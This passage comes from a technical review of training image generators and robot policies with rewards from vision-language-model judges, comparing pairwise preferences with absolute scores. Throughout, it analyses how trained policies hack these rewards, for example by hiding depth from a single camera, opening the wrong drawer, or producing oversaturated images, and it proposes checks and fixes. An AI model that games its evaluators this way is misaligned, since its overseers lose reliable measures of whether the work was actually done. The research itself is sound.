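|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −1.53 | 0.720 | −0.62 | 0 | −1.53 |
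| 2 | 0.72 | −1.09 | 0.721 | −0.54 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.65 | 0.722 | −0.45 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.74 | −0.22 | 0.723 | −0.37 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.724 | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.725 | −0.21 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.726 | −0.13 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.53 | 0.760 | 2.62 | 1 | 1.53 |

With the even scores, a gap of 0.07 between best and worst becomes a gap of about 3 in the advantages, as Wang and colleagues say. The win rates have a standard deviation 14 times as large (0.33 against 0.023), but they lead to exactly the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. A larger spread therefore can't help by itself.

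Wang and colleagues also derive an update size proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. This holds only if the differences between scores stay the same while σ shrinks. In practice they shrink together, so the update for a group of near-ties is about as large as for any other group, rather than growing without bound. That is still a problem, because near-ties should produce a smaller update.

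Win rates do change the advantages when the scores are uneven. In the second group, image 8's advantage is 2.62 when computed from scores and 1.53 when computed from win rates. If image 8 scores high because it exploits a quirk of the judge, using win rates limits how hard one update pushes the generator towards that quirk. However, win rates can also amplify several tiny differences in the same group. Image 7's advantage rises from −0.13 to 1.09, although its score is only 0.006 above the lowest.

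### Coin flips

Suppose all eight images are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random. Each image wins 3.5 of its seven comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. An image that wins five gets an advantage of about 1.1, and one that wins two gets about −1.1. These advantages are due entirely to noise, but they are as large as those that real differences in quality would produce.

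Unlike random noise, a judge's bias does not tend to cancel out over many prompts. If the judge slightly prefers the darker of two similar images, darker images get higher win rates in group after group, and the generator drifts towards dark pictures much as it would if trained on scores. Apart from limiting the effect of outliers, win rates can help only if the judge ranks images more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them.

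There are simpler remedies for amplification that don't require comparisons. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a biased estimate of the advantage, which can be much too large. It suggests leaving out prompts whose images get similar rewards, using judges that discriminate better, or changing the normalization, for example by subtracting the mean without dividing.

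If we only subtract the group mean, the largest advantage in the even group is 0.035, compared with 0.35 in a group with scores from 0.1 to 0.8, so near-ties have little influence. Win rates lose this benefit because they don't show whether an image won easily or by luck. Even random comparisons spread them by about 0.19, more than half the 0.33 spread of a perfect ranking.

Wang and colleagues reply that smaller advantages only slow the drift, since the generator still learns to optimize for unreliable scores. Their objection is fair when the judge has a persistent bias, but it applies equally to biased comparisons.

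### The Pref-GRPO experiment

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. They tested it on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 other prompts, each with one to five requirements. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge whether each image met its prompt's requirements. Its judgments matched the majority of five people in 83% of the 400 cases checked.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench overall | Text in images | Logical reasoning | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
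|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 32.18 | 30.91 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 31.32 | 28.18 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 33.07 | 31.01 | 64.85 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 34.44 | 32.05 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | – | – | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 47.13 | 44.09 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

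GenEval is an older test of whether images have the right objects, colours and positions. Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and its largest gains were in writing legible text and following prompts that require reasoning.

The model trained on HPSv2 has a higher aesthetic score than the base model, even though its pictures are oversaturated. It also improved on the three other automatic measures of image quality that Wang and colleagues used. Such measures can evidently fail to detect this kind of reward hacking, so the evidence that Pref-GRPO reduces it is mainly sample images, which keep the look of the base model.

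Pref-GRPO also took its pairwise preferences from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons at length before it picks a winner. The main comparison therefore changed the judge, the question and the form of the reward all at once.

One ablation partly separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the judge. Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary UnifiedReward scores, counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, and trained on the resulting win rates. This raised the UniGenBench score from 63.62 to 64.32, which is 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gained over training on UnifiedReward scores. On GenEval, it accounted for 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained. Most of the improvement came from replacing the scores with comparisons by a reasoning judge.

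The drift towards dark images, however, was already much weaker in the ablation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective stabilises training. Their pictures support this, and the limit on outliers could explain it, but the larger standard deviation can't. The comparison lacks a run in which UnifiedReward-Think scores each image alone, which would have shown how much of the remaining gain came from comparing images and how much from a better judge.

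They also flipped 10% of the comparisons at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. Because the errors were random, as in Müller and Kudenko's test, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a judge that repeats the same mistake.

### Tests that change less at once

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the question in *RewardDance*. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge and used each to train FLUX.1-dev and the commercial generator Seedream-3.0. People then checked whether the images showed what the prompts described.

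| Judge | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Score from an added output layer | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Score from the probability of "yes" to a question about one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked whether the image beats a reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Training with the comparison scored 1.4 points higher than training with the similar single-image question for one generator and 0.6 points higher for the other. The training method was ReFL, which adjusts the generator by backpropagating from the judge's output. Unlike GRPO, ReFL doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so this gain can't come from removing an illusory advantage. It suggests that comparing gives a somewhat better signal, although the judge also saw an extra image of good quality. The choice of that image affected the score, which in another test was 83.6 with references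 from the best of 16 candidates and 80.6 with references from the worst.

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared pairwise win rates with separate scores as rewards for a model that generates driving scenes, keeping all other settings the same. Scores brought little improvement and sometimes caused visible artifacts, while win rates consistently produced vehicles with better shapes and lighting. The paper attributes the weaker results from scores to amplified score differences. But the pairwise judge was also more accurate on held-out preferences, which could explain the result.

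### Changing the judge

The quality of the judge often matters more than whether it gives scores or preferences. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Pref-GRPO, kept win rates as the reward but replaced UnifiedReward-Think with a judge that adapts its criteria to each prompt. The UniGenBench score rose from 68.89 to 73.95, almost as large a gain as the earlier one from replacing UnifiedReward scores with Pref-GRPO. The absolute figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because a different model did the grading. Part of the gain came from averaging separate verdicts on aspects such as visual quality. With the overall verdict alone, the score was 71.13.

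In the same study, FLUX.1-dev scored lower on UniGenBench after training on scores from HPSv2, HPSv3 or PickScore than it had before training, which matches the earlier pattern. The model trained on PickScore had the highest PickScore of all, which is consistent with reward hacking.

It also extends the method to video. Training the video generator Wan2.1 on scores from VideoReward made its videos more static, and a measure of movement fell from 58.6 to 41.6. With win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, the measure was almost unchanged, at 58.3, and it rose only with the new judge, to 70.8.

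Two further experiments vary only the judge. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used the same training recipe with judges fitted to different numbers of human preferences. The trained generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the judge was fitted to 10,000 preferences, and in 64.2% when it was fitted to about 5.6 million. Wu, Gao and colleagues enlarged their judge from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, which raised Seedream-3.0's score from 74.9 to 84.8. They also report that rewards from larger judges varied more late in training, which they interpret as a sign of resistance to hacking. This evidence is indirect, because a noisy judge can also make rewards vary.

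### The case for better scores

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, draw the opposite conclusion from the weakness of existing scores and train a better scorer. Their model writes a checklist for the image, marks each item, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it partly on preferences, but it never receives two images together.

This training reduced the share of pairs that Qwen3.5-9B scored equally from 40.9% to 12.2% in one benchmark and from 56.6% to 20.7% in another. With the new scores as the reward, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, and two other image generators also improved.

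Bai and colleagues also tracked the spread of scores while training an image editor. By step 300, the spread had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with an older judge eight times its size. A good scorer can therefore keep telling images apart as the generator improves, an ability Wang and colleagues found lacking in scores. In most runs, Bai and colleagues also divided the advantages by a global standard deviation, presumably taken over many prompts, which would keep a single group of near-ties from getting full-sized advantages.

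The paper's objection to pairwise judges is order bias. Three Qwen models changed their choice on 25.5% to 54.7% of the pairs when the two images were swapped. However, the paper includes no generator trained with a pairwise reward, so its results show that scores can work well but don't establish that they work better than pairwise preferences.

### Hacking a win rate

A policy can still hack a reward based on comparisons. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment, with written solutions instead of images, in which the policy hacked the pairwise reward faster than the reward for single solutions. This happened because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had expected the judge to be harder to fool when it saw two solutions side by side.

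Scoring each answer separately was no safer in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images. Two of four GRPO runs that used such scores ended in reward hacking, including one in which the model replied to everything with repeated exclamation marks.

Win rates also make hacking harder to notice. Without ties, the win rates in a group always average one half, however good or bad the images are. The usual warning sign, a rising average reward while quality falls, therefore can't appear. A team has to track some outside measure instead, as Wang, Zang and colleagues did with CLIP similarity.

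In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, GRPO trains each response to beat the others. This is harmful when the reward is meant to encourage variety, and in one of their tests a language model collapsed onto the majority answer. With win rates, beating the others is the aim, so there is no conflict. But a win rate doesn't encourage variety either, and a generator can win by making every image in the style the judge prefers.

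### The cost of judging every pair

A group of G images needs G scores but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight images and 120 for sixteen. Wang and colleagues measured the time per training step for four groups:

| Images per group | Requests for scores | Time | Requests for comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Judging time grows more slowly than the number of requests because the judge processes many at once. It is also a small part of the total, since making the images takes much longer. In the later study by Wang, Zang and colleagues, a whole step with nine images per prompt took 109 seconds with UnifiedReward scores, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 143 with the new judge.

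Larger groups need a way to reduce the number of comparisons, and *IRPM* (2026) lists two from earlier work. For a group of G images, a knockout tournament takes roughly G log G comparisons, and comparing every image with one sampled reference takes about G. An image's reward then depends on which images it happens to be compared with. *You Only Judge Once* instead has the judge process all the candidates in a single pass.

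Four groups of eight images contain exactly 112 pairs, so with 112 requests Wang and colleagues must also have judged each pair in only one order. This matters if the judge has order bias. Suppose it always picks the second image, and the program always puts the image with the lower number first. Image 8 then wins every comparison and image 1 loses every one, so their advantages are 1.53 and −1.53 whatever they show. Placing the images in random order would make these results random, and judging each pair in both orders would remove the effect but double the number of requests.

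## Does a reward model fitted to preferences resist exploitation?

A reward model fitted to preferences learns from pairs, but it scores one image or clip at a time while the agent trains. Comparison can therefore protect against reward hacking only by producing better labels, and distillation only by producing a network that is harder to exploit than the VLM. The evidence shows little sign of either kind of protection when the VLM itself misjudges the scene, but most of it comes from experiments that don't separate the effect of comparison from that of distillation.

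### Two questions, four cells

Crossing the VLM's question with the use of its answers gives four cells.

| | Direct use | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | The CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues; the direct scores of Klissarov and colleagues | VLM Score, the baseline of Wang and colleagues; ERL-VLM |
| Pairwise preference | Pref-GRPO; PLARE; the step-by-step queries of Chen and colleagues | RL-VLM-F; VLM-AR3L; the preferences of Klissarov and colleagues |

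PLARE is a borderline case, because the VLM's preferences train the policy itself and never become a reward. Published comparisons between the cells differ in what they change:

| Comparison | Changes the question | Changes distillation | Also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F and VLM Score | Yes | No | Loss |
| ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F | Yes | No | Loss and sampling |
| VLM-AR3L's transition model and asking the VLM at every step | No | Yes | Number of queries |
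| PLARE and RL-VLM-F on the same preferences | No | Yes | Training algorithm |
| Preferences and direct scores in Klissarov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – |
| RL-VLM-F and CLIP similarity | Yes | Yes | VLM |

All six comparisons measure task performance, which is weak evidence about exploitation because an agent can fail either by exploiting its reward or by getting too little guidance from it. The clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from other experiments, most of which cover only one cell.

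### A gripper in front of the ball

Some errors come from what the camera can't show. In one experiment, Gemma-3, an open VLM from Google, rewarded a simulated robot arm for reaching a red ball. After training, the gripper came close enough to the ball in only 7% of attempts. In more than 80%, it stopped in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, where it seemed to be at the ball but could be well in front of or behind it.

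The experimenters had built both an absolute and a relative reward. The published prompt for this task specifies an absolute one, which is minus the distance in pixels between the gripper and the ball in a single image. It also says that if the ball isn't visible, it must be behind the gripper and is therefore probably close. The prompt is partly at fault, because pixel distance ignores depth. Even a VLM with perfect depth perception could have given full reward with the gripper anywhere on the camera's line of sight to the ball.

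Gemma-3 also judged depth badly. Its rewards correlated with true closeness at 0.6 when the gripper and ball were at the same depth, but at −0.2 when they differed only in depth.

Using a front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half raised success to 41%. In each view, every position on one line through the ball looks right. The two lines cross only at the ball, so the average reward is highest there. The experiment covered a single task with few training runs, but the geometry applies to any judge given one camera view.

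Comparing images would not restore the missing depth. Suppose a camera in front of the ball takes two images, the first with the gripper 2 centimetres to the left of the ball and the second with the gripper 20 centimetres in front of it. The second image looks better whether the VLM scores the two separately or compares them.

People comparing clips have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot from Christiano and colleagues' human-preference experiments that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People kept comparing new clips during training, but clips from the same camera don't show depth any better. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

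### Distracting features

Pairwise comparison may also make a judge more sensitive to features irrelevant to the task. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on language models that judge text. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Then they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with the same factual content, and asked the judges again.

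The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in 9% when the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better overall. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for one position is unlikely to explain the gap.

In another test, both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, and the judges assessed only the formatting. They declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues also gave a more assertive tone to answers that broke some of the instructions. The judges then became much worse at picking the correct answer in comparisons, especially if the other answer broke only one or two instructions, but their scores stayed about as accurate as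 before.

The results may exaggerate how well scores resist distraction. Suppose an assertive tone would raise an answer's score by 0.2 points, but the judge gives only whole numbers. Only about one answer in five gets a higher score, so most pairs keep their order. But the average score still rises by 0.2, and a reward model fitted to many such scores can learn to favor the tone. Tripathi and colleagues weighted the scores by the judge's probabilities, which should reduce rounding, but the many ties suggest the scores were still coarse. The test also lacks a neutral rewrite, which would show how often preferences change after any rewording.

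A small distraction can have a large effect on a reward fitted to comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently the VLM prefers a feature. If a VLM picks the darker of two otherwise equal images 90% of the time, the fitted reward gap between them is 2.2, the same as for a real improvement that the VLM recognises 90% of the time. Absolute scores could instead differ by 0.02 for the darkness and 0.3 for the improvement.

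The percentages apply to text, but the same thing could happen with images, because a robot controls where its arm is and what the arm hides. A VLM that has to pick between two images of the same closed drawer will pick for some other reason, such as the position of the gripper. Letting the VLM abstain reduces this risk. The VLMs that Wu and colleagues tested abstained on 76% of nearly identical frames, far more often than the text judges declared ties.

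An image generator has much more freedom because it controls every pixel. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, training on absolute scores produced oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures, so absolute scoring doesn't reliably protect against distracting features in image generation.

### Rewards for failed attempts

A false positive is a reward for behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied false positives in three games. The agents received the game's own reward for reaching a goal, plus a VLM reward when their behaviour matched an instruction. The VLM measured the match by cosine similarity, so the method used an absolute score directly.

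The VLMs gave high similarity scores even when the behaviour didn't follow the instruction, including when the researchers negated instructions, swapped the order of two steps or cut one step out. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the agent has to fetch a key and escape from a room, agents earned VLM rewards for falling off cliffs.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
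| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With a VLM reward for the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a VLM reward for recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents with a VLM reward scored lower than agents without one in all three games, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small.

Huang and colleagues then compared false positives with false negatives, which are missing rewards for correct behaviour. They started with a correct reward for each subgoal. In one version they removed some of these rewards, and in the other they kept them all but added one-off rewards of 0.1 at unrelated places. The false positives did more harm. The agent keeps exploring when a reward is missing, but a false reward draws it to the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks had very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate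 the effect.

Their remedy is to reward the agent only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold q. They set q from examples of correct behaviour so that most real successes pass. They also subtract f, the share of time steps at which the VLM recently judged the instruction to be fulfilled:

r = max(1 − f, 0) if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise

If the VLM reports "climb the ladder" 40% of the time, the reward for it falls from 1 to 0.6. This subtraction raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 with the VLM that judged only the current frame. On Crafter, the threshold alone raised the score from 9.4 to 10.7, but adding the subtraction lowered it to 8.0.

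Generative VLMs make this kind of error too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM's yes-or-no verdict on success as the only reward for a robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The VLM often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues address this by having a second VLM rewrite the instruction until the verdicts match a few labelled demonstrations. They score each instruction by the share of unfinished clips the VLM rejects when given it, plus 0.01 times the share of successes the VLM accepts. The small weight prioritizes avoiding false positives, but it also means that an instruction that always leads to "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. They therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best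 result.

Even a model built for robotics scores some failures too high and some successes too low. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

Fitting a reward to pairwise preferences can create a false positive in this sense, although a preference can't be one itself because it only ranks one image above another. Suppose a VLM prefers an image with the wrong drawer open to one with every drawer closed in 90% of comparisons, but prefers the right drawer to the wrong one in only 55%. If the fitted reward is 0 for closed drawers, it is 2.2 for the wrong drawer and 2.4 for the right one. An agent that finds the wrong drawer easier to open loses little reward by opening it.

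### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the same pattern in two reward models for robots. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of attempts, and in another 14% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The table shows how these shares changed, in percentage points, after training with different rewards.

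| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on both comparisons and progress labels, while RoboReward-8B learned from scores of 1 to 5. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using comparisons rather than scores. But the comparisons in Robometer's training data gave no visible protection against exploitation. Using Robometer instead of the true reward raised wrong-drawer failures by about 9 points, and using RoboReward-8B raised them by about 10.

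The effect also appeared on a real robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts, the policies trained on Robometer in 24%, and those trained on true completion in 10%.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether success rises during training, which it did with every reward. The other is whether the reward model ranks successes above failures. For attempts by the starting policy, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure is high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

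Luo and colleagues explain the growth in wrong-drawer failures with a result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The best policy then produces outcome c with probability

p_new(c) = p_old(c) × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

where E is an average over attempts by the starting policy. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

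Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The overall average of 0.32 implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. If we treat every attempt as having the average score for its outcome and set β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts. Wrong-drawer failures also rise, from 14% to 23%, even though they score slightly below successes. Other failures fall from 69% to 47%.

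If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, as it did with another starting policy, the success rate can eventually fall. In a simpler setup where the policy only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, strong optimisation made it concentrate on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs.

A team can use the formula to check a candidate reward model before training. The team runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and scores them with the reward model. If a wrong-object failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. In one task, a robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and they predicted which of three arrangements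 would lead to exploitation. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

They also found a fix for simulated training that requires neither comparisons nor a new reward model. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its original position, then renders the images again for Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress, so it earns little reward.

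### What distillation can fix and what it can add

Distillation can smooth out isolated errors. Suppose a VLM gives a score of 0.1 to 19 of 20 very similar views of a closed drawer, but always gives 0.9 to the last one. If these scores are used directly as reward, a policy can learn to hold the arm in the position that produces the last view and collect 0.9. A distilled reward model that can't tell the views apart predicts their average, 0.14, which leaves little to exploit.

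A reward model fitted to preferences can lose accuracy because it scores each image without seeing the other. *ReinDriveGen* measured this effect with two networks that judged generated vehicles, both built on the same frozen image encoder and trained on preferences. The network that processed both images together predicted 95% of the test preferences correctly, while the one that scored each image separately, trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, predicted 91%.

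The reward model is usually much smaller than the VLM and makes errors of its own. Between rounds of labelling, a policy can exploit images that the reward model overrates, even if the VLM would rate them correctly. Müller and Kudenko label 20 pairs every 4,000 steps, which is eight episodes in their MetaWorld tasks. New labels can correct the reward model only if the labelled pairs include the images that the policy is exploiting.

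New preference labels can take a while to correct an exploit. In the published algorithms for VLM-PBRS and RL-VLM-F, the image buffer keeps growing and the program samples from it at random. After 400,000 steps, images from the latest 4,000 make up 1% of the buffer. A round of 20 pairs contains 40 images, so on average it includes 0.4 from the latest steps. If the policy starts using an exploit during those steps, the next round will probably contain no images of it. Drawing some pairs only from recent episodes would fix this without adding queries.

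Fresh labels don't help when the VLM makes the same mistake as the reward model. If the policy learns to hold the gripper in front of the ball, more of the new images show the gripper there, and the VLM keeps labeling them as good. Training on these labels reinforces the reward model's error, and a low loss on them can make the model look reliable.

Leaving out the reward model avoids some of these problems. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* argues that errors in a fitted reward spread first to the critic, the network that estimates future returns, and then to the policy. Its method, PLARE, did better than RL-VLM-F on the same preferences. But Chen and colleagues found that a distilled transition model did better than querying the VLM at every step. The two results don't directly conflict, because PLARE trains on fixed recordings, while the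 agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments collected their own experience. Neither result shows how often the policy exploited its reward.

### Over-optimisation of fitted rewards

Researchers have measured the exploitation of fitted rewards most carefully in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and fitted other reward models, called proxies, to its preferences. As training pushed up the proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

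R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and this β is unrelated to the earlier penalty. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

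A KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given distance, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score there. Luo and colleagues similarly found that gentler optimisation against Robometer only slowed the growth in wrong-object failures.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied language models trained directly on preferences. The same formula fitted the results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem, and smaller models relied more on length. PLARE also trains its policy directly on preferences, so it may have the same weakness, though these experiments didn't test robots.

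More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true gain over the starting policy:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. With p = 1, the second term in the minimum is 9.2 for 5,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 50,000. If K exceeds both values, ten times as many labels raise the limit by only 12%.

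In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of written responses, and the proxies fitted to those labels had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was then slightly worse.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and they chose the comparisons in advance. Their result therefore doesn't cover methods that keep labelling new behaviour, or judges that make the same mistake every time. A VLM that can't detect depth, for example, may train the policy toward the wrong behaviour long before the number of labels becomes the limit.

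These studies show that reward models fitted to preferences are exploitable. None of them fitted a second proxy to absolute scores from the same gold model, so they don't show whether models fitted to scores are more exploitable.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that answers both questions would use the same VLM, starting policy and training algorithm in all four cells. It would also have to give every agent its reward in the same form. If comparisons produced a transition reward and scores produced a state reward, any difference between them could come from the form of the reward rather than from what the VLM was asked.

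One solution is to give a single reward at the end of each episode. In the scoring cells, the VLM scores the final clip from 0 to 1. In the comparing cells, it compares that clip with five fixed reference clips, ranging from an untouched drawer to a fully open one, and the reward is the share of references that the clip beats. The order of the two clips in each prompt is random. The scoring prompt should describe the same five stages, so that the references give the comparing cells as little extra information as possible.

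In the two direct cells, the agent receives this number. In the two distilled cells, a reward model is trained on the VLM's answers and predicts a reward for the final clip. The scoring version needs two reward models so that the effect of the question can be separated from the effect of the loss. One is fitted by squared error, and the other is fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss after a program turns the scores into preferences.

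With episodes of 500 steps, a million steps contain 2,000 episodes and require 10,000 comparisons. The scoring conditions should also get 10,000 queries, or five scores per episode. Because each comparison includes two clips, a second set of runs should match the number of clips instead of the number of queries. Comparing every episode with the same fixed references avoids a drawback that Bai and colleagues see in comparing only some pairs.

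Each task should contain a known loophole, such as a single camera view or a second drawer, and have a matching version without it. If pairwise preferences outperform absolute scores only in the version without the loophole, exploitation is the likely reason. Training on the true reward would show how often the policy uses the loophole when doing so earns nothing.

The simulator should record true success and use of the loophole throughout training, not only for the best saved policy. Detecting small effects will also require many attempts. Luo and colleagues tested five trained policies per reward on 512 attempts each, and their estimate of the difference between Robometer and the true reward still had a margin of error of about 4 points.

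In the distilled cells, the VLM should also judge some of the final policy's clips, and the reward model should not train on those judgments. If the reward model rates a failed attempt highly and the VLM doesn't, the policy has exploited the reward model, and more frequent labels might fix it. If both rate it highly, the policy has exploited the VLM, and fixing that requires changing what the VLM sees or improving how well it judges.
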